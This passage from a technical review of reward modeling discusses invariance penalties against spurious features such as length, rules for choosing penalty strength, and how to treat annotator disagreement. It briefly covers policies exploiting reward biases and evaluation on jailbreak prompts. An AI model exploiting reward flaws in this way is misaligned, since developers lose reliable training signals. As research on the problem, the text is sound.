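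The nearly equal numbers of policies matter because the best of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of 60 equally good policies will look about 4.6 points better than it is. The best of 56 will be overestimated by almost the same amount, so the comparison between the two groups is reasonably fair. It supports the claim that some settings of the penalty beat the deductions the researchers tried, but it doesn't show that a developer could have found those settings in advance, since the researchers state no rule for choosing among the 60.

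Values of λ don't transfer easily either, because the same λ imposes a heavier penalty when there are more bins. Averaging the penalty over pairs of bins instead of summing it would remove most of this difference.

In the experiment on concepts in reviews, Wang and colleagues used a different λ for each dataset:

| Penalty | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
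| Marginal | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The conditional penalty lowered accuracy by about 15 points on IMDB, where it was three times as strong as on the other datasets. The penalty may have been too strong. Measuring accuracy at several values of λ would help to settle this.

Yang and colleagues tested how sensitive their factored model is to its settings by varying one weight at a time and measuring average accuracy on seven mathematical benchmarks, five of which differ from the training data. Accuracy was stable when the weight on the adversary's loss was between 0.01 and 0.1, but it had dropped at 0.2. It was also stable when the factor that multiplies the adversary's reversed gradient was between 0.25 and 2. The two results probably show the same thing, because the adversary's push on the representation is proportional to the product of the two settings. With the other setting at its default, both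 ranges correspond to products between about 0.01 and 0.1. Doubling both defaults at once would put the product above that range.

The weights on compression and reconstruction had a wider stable range, from 0.0001 to 0.01, although Yang and colleagues also give 0.01 as an example of compressing the causal part too much. All these ranges describe only accuracy, and a developer would also need to know how sensitivity to length changes within them.

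Ovinnikov and colleagues, who learned rewards for simulated robots, write that the best λ depends strongly on the data and the environment, and that tuning it automatically would overcome the main limitation of their method. They used values of 0.01 and 0.05 in one small grid world and tried values from 0.1 to 100 for the robots. For each robot, they reported the three values that did best under the changed physics, although the method is supposed to handle that change without seeing it first. They also tried four nonzero strengths of their own penalty but only two of the competing smoothness penalty, which gave their method more chances to do well.

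### Low penalties without invariance

Choosing the model with the lowest penalty fails because a reward model that gives every response the same score minimizes the penalty, since its scores don't depend on anything. In Veitch and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs, when the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every input, and its accuracy on the worst group was 0%.

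For a reward model, a constant score has a loss of 0.693 per comparison, whatever the value of λ. A reward with loss L and penalty P therefore has a lower total only if

L + λP < 0.693.

The ideal reward in the imaginary dataset has a loss of 0.325. It also has a positive marginal penalty, because long answers are more often accurate. With two length groups and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, its squared MMD is 0.29, so a constant reward has a lower penalized loss once λ exceeds about 1.3.

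A constant reward is easy to detect because it can't rank anything. Shrinking the rewards is harder to notice. In the earlier example, one length bin contains the rewards {0, 1} and another contains {1, 2}. Dividing all four by 10 lowers the squared MMD from 0.432 to 0.0099 without changing any ranking. Shrinking the ideal reward's gap from 2.2 to 0.22 raises its preference loss by 0.286 but lowers its squared MMD by 0.284, so the smaller reward has the lower total once λ exceeds about 1.

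Shrinkage can also make a policy look less biased. Smaller rewards act like a larger β, so the policy stays closer to its starting point and exploits all features less, including good ones. In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, this could produce an excellent score. A constant reward would leave the starting model unchanged, and on their measure even a model that uses the planted phrase in 80% of its responses to every prompt scores almost 0%. They report no score for the starting model, so their results don't rule out shrinkage as a partial explanation for the improvement.

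Either of two simple changes makes the penalty insensitive to scale. The program can divide the rewards by their standard deviation before computing the MMD, which gives a squared MMD of 0.49 for the example both before and after the division by 10. Or it can set the kernel's width to the median distance between rewards, which gives 0.432 both times. In either case, the gradient must also pass through the standard deviation or the width. Otherwise, training will still tend to shrink the rewards.

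The measure of spread should use only responses to the same prompt. If it pools responses across prompts, the reward model can inflate it by adding a different large constant to each prompt's rewards, which lowers the penalty without changing the policy. Yang and colleagues normalize rewards during policy training, which removes the effect of scale on the policy but does not change what the reward model learns.

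### Leaving out one source

Research on domain generalization, which trains models for data sources they have never seen, met this problem before reward modeling did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), distinguished three selection rules that researchers often used without saying which:

- *Training-domain validation* holds out part of every training source and picks the model that is most accurate on the combined held-out data.
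- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains one model per source, each time without that source, and tests it on the source left out. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on everything.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the model that is most accurate on data from the test setting. Because this is a kind of cheating, they allowed only 20 looks at those data per method and no early stopping.

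The rule for choosing the penalty's strength can determine whether a method seems to work. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, on colored digits, a standard test for invariant learning, most of the gains from domain generalization methods disappear when test data isn't used for selection.

Leaving out one source seems the natural substitute, but it can go badly wrong. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) lists accuracies on unseen sources in DomainNet, a large collection of images in different styles:

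| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 40.6 ± 0.2 |
| IRM | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 33.5 ± 3.0 |
| Covariance matching (CORAL) | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 41.1 ± 0.1 |
| MMD penalty | 39.4 ± 0.8 | 23.4 ± 9.4 |

Changing the selection rule barely affects ordinary training, but the MMD penalty loses 16 points and its results become very erratic. Neither IRM nor the MMD penalty does better than ordinary training under either rule. These penalties compare image sources instead of length bins, so the numbers don't carry over to reward models, but they show how much results can depend on the selection rule.

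*Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, calls leaving out one source the most common strategy and adds that the results depend heavily on which source serves for validation. The imaginary dataset suggests why. Ordinary training on a site where the accurate answer is longer in 70% of pairs gives length a reward of 0.59, if the network reads accuracy correctly 75% of the time. The reward for length that would do best on a held-out site depends on that site:

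| Share of held-out pairs in which the accurate answer is longer | Best reward for length there |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.59 |

Leave-one-source-out validation selects a λ that suits the shift between the available sources. That λ removes the length bias completely only if length is uninformative or misleading in the source left out. If length is predictive in the same way in every source, leaving one out is no better than ordinary validation.

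For reward models, the sources must also share annotation standards. If the held-out annotators are noisier, the log loss will favor smaller rewards and therefore a larger λ, even when there is no bias to remove. Refitting one scale factor on the held-out comparisons before computing the loss would prevent this.

Another difficulty is the amount of training. With four sources and five values of λ, the developer has to train 20 reward models before the final one. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids the rule partly for this reason, and partly because leaving out one of only two sources removes much of the training data. It selects models on a separate validation set that matches neither the training data nor the test data. Some experiments in the clinical study also use a separate validation environment, where the spurious correlation has a value between its values in training and testing. A developer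 of reward models could build such a set by having annotators judge a few hundred pairs in which the better answer is usually the shorter one. This requires new labels, but far fewer than a training set does.

### Keeping models with no detectable dependence

If the developer has measured the spurious feature, one source may be enough. Makar and colleagues, in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), choose both the penalty strength and the kernel width in two steps:

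1. They compute the MMD on each of several validation folds, use a t-test to check whether it differs from zero, and discard every model with a p-value below 0.05.
2. They pick the best-performing model among the rest.

The rule uses validation folds because a model can overfit the penalty, making the MMD on the training data lower than the true one. The rule also avoids both traps described above. A constant reward passes the t-test but loses to any useful model in the second step. Shrinking the rewards doesn't help a model pass, because once rewards are small compared with the kernel's width, the average MMD and its variation between folds shrink together.

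A model can pass this test simply because the test is too weak to detect the model's dependence. With five folds, the test rejects a model only if the average MMD exceeds 1.24 times the standard deviation between folds. A model whose true MMD equals that standard deviation would pass more often than not. A developer with less validation data would therefore tend to accept a smaller λ, even though less data doesn't justify tolerating more bias.

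The test also needs the unbiased estimate of squared MMD. The biased estimate is above zero on average even for a perfectly invariant reward, so with enough folds the test would reject such a reward. Larger folds don't solve this, because the bias and the variation between folds shrink at the same rate. A better version of the rule would set a tolerance in advance and keep only models whose dependence is below it with high confidence, so that scarce data would make a model less likely to be kept instead of more likely.

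The rule also depends on the causal graph. With the planted phrase, a test of marginal dependence would reject the perfect reward, and the second step could not recover it.

### Testing on edited pairs

Edited pairs test invariance more directly and can reveal when a penalty doesn't fit the causal graph. In Veitch and colleagues' clothing task, where the marginal penalty backfired, choosing its strength by marginal dependence would have led to a stronger penalty, while choosing it by testing on swapped adjectives would have led to no penalty.

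A developer could pad a few hundred answers, measure the average change in reward and choose the smallest λ that brings this change below a tolerance. The tolerance can come from the policy. A bonus of b for padding multiplies the policy's odds of a padded answer by exp(b/β), so allowing the odds to rise by at most half with β = 0.2 requires

b ≤ 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.08.

If the change in reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers, estimating its average from 100 pairs gives a standard error of 0.05, which is too coarse for this tolerance. With 625 pairs, the standard error is 0.02. The developer should also check the individual changes, since positive and negative changes can cancel in the average. The developer should also compare b with the typical reward gap between good and bad answers, since shrinking all rewards could otherwise be enough to pass.

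This rule assumes that the edits change nothing else that matters, which is doubtful for edits to length because rewriting introduces errors. It also covers only the features the developer thought to edit. A λ that removes the bonus for padding may leave or increase a bonus for confident tone.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

No selection rule can determine how much accuracy to give up for a given amount of invariance. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, considered adding an invariance score to the prediction error with a fixed weight. They found no weight that would suit every dataset and concluded that the balance remains "a matter of human preference". They suggested treating accuracy and invariance as separate goals and looking for models that no other model beats on both.

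Their own invariance score is less useful. A constant representation gets a perfect 0, as they acknowledge. Their method of estimating the score is also flawed. They compare a predictor's average output in one environment with its average in a second environment, reweighted so that its inputs resemble those of the first. Because they use the same predictor in both, reweighting makes the two averages equal for any predictor, apart from sampling error and errors in the weights. Fitting a separate predictor in each environment would avoid this.

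For a reward model, the trade-off curve could show the loss on ordinary held-out comparisons against the average change in reward when an editor pads an answer. In the imaginary dataset, with a network that reads accuracy correctly 75% of the time, three points on the curve would be:

| Reward for length | Loss on the same source | Factor by which the policy's odds of a long answer rise (β = 0.2) |
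|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.576 | 19 |
| 0.30 | 0.584 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 0.611 | 1 |

Halving the bonus reduces predictive fit only a quarter as much as removing it, yet eliminates most of the policy's extra preference for long answers. Reporting only a single λ chosen by one rule would hide this tradeoff. Wang and colleagues come close to reporting it for discrimination by plotting bias scores and win rates at several values of λ. The final bias estimate should come from edited pairs that the developer didn't use to choose λ, because the λ that looks best on one set of pairs will partly reflect luck.

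## Annotator disagreement: bias to remove or values to model

Training a reward model to be invariant across annotators discards whatever makes one pool of annotators choose differently from another. Preference modeling is meant to capture some of those differences, because people can reasonably want different things. Whether to remove or model them matters because annotators disagree often, and often about features that designers call spurious.

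*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Excluding pairs that everyone considered tied or nearly tied, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Verbosity was the most common cause the researchers identified, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

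### Two pools and one feature

Suppose every comparison offers a blunt answer and a gentle one that are equally accurate. Pool A chooses the blunt answer 70% of the time, and pool B chooses it 30% of the time. The log odds of these choices are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and −0.85. The result of training depends on how the developer combines the pools:

| Training | Reward for bluntness | Loss on pool A | Loss on pool B |
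|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal pools | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One reward, 80% of data from pool A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Invariant across the pools | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A separate reward for each pool | +0.85 and −0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In the second row, blunt answers win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of comparisons, which gives them a reward advantage of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. Policy training then amplifies the majority's preference. With β = 0.2, this advantage multiplies the odds of a blunt answer by 12, so a policy that began with even odds would write blunt answers 92% of the time.

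Invariant training gives bluntness zero reward whatever the mix of the two pools, because no nonzero reward is right for both. This protects pool B from the majority, but the outcome then depends on the starting model. A policy trained on a reward that ignores bluntness keeps the starting model's odds of a blunt answer. If that model is nearly always gentle, the policy will be too, which favors pool B over pool A.

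### Why the choices cannot settle the matter

Pool A may have worked under time pressure and favored blunt answers because they are quicker to read, while pool B's instructions included an example that praised politeness. Bluntness would then deserve no reward. Alternatively, pool A may value directness and pool B may find it rude, in which case giving bluntness zero reward ignores what both groups want.

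To see that choices can't distinguish these accounts, write each pool's reward for bluntness as g + b, where g is the part the designer should keep and b is that pool's bias:

| Explanation | g | Bias in pool A | Bias in pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pools are biased | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 |
| Only pool B is biased | +0.85 | 0 | −1.69 |
| The pools have different values | +0.85 for A, −0.85 for B | 0 | 0 |

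Every row predicts the same choices, so more comparisons of the same kind would fit all three equally well.

Anonymous data are even less informative. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that an even split between two answers is compatible with three situations: everyone chooses at random, half the annotators always choose one answer and half the other, or nobody has a preference but the interface forces a choice.

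As noted earlier, asking the same people twice helps. If +1 stands for choosing the blunt answer and −1 for choosing the gentle one, Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as

τ = average product of one person's two answers − (average answer)².

τ also equals twice the difference between how often two randomly chosen people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree. With equal pools, two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time. If everyone in pool A chooses the blunt answer 70% of the time and everyone in pool B chooses it 30% of the time, one person's two answers disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so τ = 0.16. If instead 70% of pool A always chose the blunt answer and the rest never did, with the reverse in pool B, single judgments would look the same, but nobody's answers would change, so τ would be 1.

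People may remember their first answer, and estimating τ also takes a lot of data. For a single comparison, about 150 people would have to answer twice before an estimate of 0.16 was twice its standard error. Even a precise estimate would not show whether a lasting difference reflects values because, as Saravanan and colleagues note, the difference could also come from annotators who consistently apply different rubrics.

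### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. An annotator's identity, objective and momentary lapses can all be hidden context. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate against other responses.

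This follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. If every pair of responses is equally common and the model can assign any reward to each response, the loss is lowest when each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A response with a higher reward has a higher average predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

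A win rate measures how many people prefer an answer, but gives little weight to how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 80% of the data come from pool A, as before, but pool B now chooses the gentle answer over the blunt one 99% of the time. If both pools' choices are equally noisy, bluntness has a utility of +0.85 for pool A and −4.6 for pool B, an average of −0.24. Blunt answers still win 56% of comparisons, so the learned reward for bluntness is +0.25, which has the wrong sign for a developer who wants to maximize average utility.

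Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it. But the researchers also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

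Hidden context doesn't cause this problem if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's utility. Under mild conditions, the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. Annotators' random lapses may be noise of this kind, but their preferences for particular answers are not.

The Borda count can also favor answers that few people want. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally common types of user value summaries as follows:

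| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first. The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer sampled. In another example from the paper, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

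Annotators who understand this rule can exploit it. In the original 80/20 mix, if pool B always chose the gentle answer instead of choosing it 70% of the time, the reward for bluntness would fall from 0.49 to 0.24.

### Rewards that represent disagreement

*Distributional rewards.* Models that predict a distribution of rewards, introduced earlier as a way to detect unrecorded context, can also guide policy training. In the version with a mean m and a standard deviation s,

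P(a preferred to b) = Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer can then train the policy on a low quantile of the distribution, which penalizes responses that divide people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data in Anthropic-HH. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training:

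| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when used without caution, so the gain comes from using the distribution cautiously. Caution suits this case because a response should be both helpful and harmless. For matters of taste, the same rule could favor answers that nobody strongly dislikes but few people want, like the medium summary.

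Distributional rewards can also identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard model on majority votes from HelpSteer2. On average, it gave the response it scored higher a 75% chance of winning when annotators agreed and a 67% chance when most of them called the pair a tie. Their distributional models were better at separating contested pairs from agreed ones, raising AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 0.16.

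Comparisons alone can't determine the size of a reward model's means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

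Reward models trained from Llama-3.2-3B on HelpSteer3, a dataset with split votes, had RewardBench accuracies of 79.4% for Bradley–Terry, 78.7% for the plain mean-and-variance model and 79.9% to 83.8% for three versions with anchors. In policy training, the anchored models kept their gains, while the plain mean-and-variance model soon deteriorated.

These results support anchors more clearly than they support modeling variance. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, and the baselines didn't have that information about quality. A judge's quality thresholds also don't directly measure how human annotators differ. Whatever its source, a variance shows that people disagree about a response but not who prefers it.

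*Annotator-conditioned rewards.* A model can learn who prefers what if it receives information about the annotator. The simplest version, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey of RLHF, gives each annotator a reliability parameter k that multiplies a shared reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(k · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

If bluntness is the only feature, this model can't represent the pools as having different values. Setting reliability k to 1 for pool A and −1 for pool B fits the data perfectly, but it describes pool B's annotators as reliably choosing the worse answer. If k can't be negative and pool A supplies most of the data, the best fit sets k to zero for pool B. The model then treats that pool's minority preference as noise from annotators who can't tell which answer is better.

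Personalized rewards avoid this by letting feature weights depend on the annotator's characteristics, so bluntness can be worth +0.85 to one pool and −0.85 to the other. They need enough data from each kind of annotator. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments showed that knowing an annotator's objective doesn't help with prompts that nobody judged under that objective.

If the dataset doesn't identify annotators' types, a developer can infer them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that alternate between estimating each annotator's type and improving a policy for each type. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) don't use annotator identities. They train a small set of reward functions so that, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score a response higher matches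 the share of annotators who prefer it. They prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error. Their trained ensembles matched annotators' shares more closely than the best possible single deterministic reward.

Such an ensemble reproduces the votes but doesn't necessarily recover the viewpoints of the annotators who cast them. In the 80/20 mix, functions that favor blunt answers would get 62% of the weight, although pool A makes up 80% of the annotators. If everyone chose at random, the ensemble would still contain two opposing viewpoints, each with half the weight. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures fit the same anonymous data. Their approach can therefore represent noise as a difference in values, while invariant training can have the opposite problem of removing real differences as if they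 were noise.

### How much of the disagreement is worth keeping

One reason to favor invariance is that people's ratings are unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for annotators who had scored very similar material more than once. On a 100-point scale, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and the minimum to a reworded version.

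The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so it is hard to attribute to the views of a particular group.

This is good evidence that many ratings are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the remaining annotators are right. People who rate nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary, so the filter may partly select for strict annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also studied ratings rather than comparisons between two concrete answers, which may be more stable.

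Instability is also a better reason to collect better data than to enforce invariance across annotators. If every pool answers equally erratically, an invariance penalty has no difference between pools to remove. If one pool is more erratic, IRM can penalize even a reward that both pools share. Invariance is best suited to artifacts that affect pools differently, as when one company's interface makes long answers more prominent than another's. Fatigue could have this effect if pools work different hours, though there is little evidence on that. Careless reading could too, but *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read responses, found no association between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.

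The main argument against invariance is that it removes both minority and majority tastes, and differences in taste may account for much of the disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements they studied involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt, and reflected individual preferences more than mistakes. If so, penalizing every feature that divides annotators would prevent the reward model from learning how much detail people want.

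That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from reading the pairs and didn't ask annotators for their reasons, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another. A sensible reason for a choice also doesn't show that the person would make it again, since someone might prefer the short answer today and the long one tomorrow and have a plausible explanation each time.

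### Removing only named artifacts

One middle position is to remove the influences that nobody would defend as values, such as the order in which answers appear, and to model the rest of the disagreement.

Suppose the interface always showed pool A the blunt answer first and pool B the gentle answer first, and everyone chooses the first answer 70% of the time. The pools would then differ exactly as in the original example. Randomizing the order would bring both to 50%, while a real difference in taste would survive. If order matters but doesn't explain everything, the developer can add a term for it to the model,

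P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r_A(y₁) − r_A(y₂) + c_A · order) for pool A, and likewise for pool B,

where order is +1 if y₁ came first and −1 otherwise. The developer then trains the policy on the rewards alone. This gives invariance to order without forcing the pools to agree about bluntness.

Another narrow approach is to remove only logical contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards labels that contradict the definition of a preference pair and models the remaining variation as a distribution of rewards. Discarding these labels is easy to defend, but it misses careless choices that happen to be consistent.

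Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, go further by using annotators' backgrounds. Their model assumes that each group has one true label for every item, and that each annotator either gives that label or "spams", answering without regard to it. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, split 80/20 between two groups, and five labels per item. The model recovered most of both groups' labels even when the groups often disagreed, whereas standard aggregation increasingly replaced the minority's labels with the majority's. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the closest earlier model.

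Small groups remain a problem because, with five labels per item, a third of items would have no label from a group that makes up 20% of annotators. The model also treats disagreement within a group as spam, so a member of pool A who sincerely prefers gentle answers would seem unreliable. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Ivey and colleagues' simulation was built to satisfy the one-label assumption and used labels for single items, so pairwise preferences would be a harder test.

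Each middle position depends on information that most preference datasets lack:

| Information | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized order and layout | Whether the display affects choices | Artifacts that nobody thought to randomize |
| The same comparison judged twice by one person | Whether the disagreement lasts | Whether a lasting difference is a value or a rubric |
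| An option to abstain | How often people have no clear preference | Whether they are indifferent, unsure or unable to compare |
| Stated reasons | Whether people apply different criteria | Whether the stated reason drove the choice |
| Annotator attributes | Which groups differ | Disagreement within groups |

Stated reasons are particularly useful where repeated labels fail. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and both can apply their own meaning consistently. If the reasons reveal such a difference, clearer instructions may remove it without changing the training objective.

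A developer may not need all of this for every comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that linking each label to just one other label from the same user allows a first-order correction to DPO that moves it closer to the average reward across user types. Repeating a few hundred comparisons, with the order randomized, would also show whether to penalize a disputed feature such as length or to give each group a separate reward for it.

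Annotator disagreement can reflect bias on one feature of a response and values on another. For safety or factual accuracy, one standard for everyone is often easier to defend, and a developer might reasonably treat departures from it as errors. For bluntness or length, separate rewards can serve both pools if the system can learn what each user prefers. If it can't, the developer must choose one policy for everyone, which could follow the average, protect the group that would lose most, or leave the starting model's style alone.
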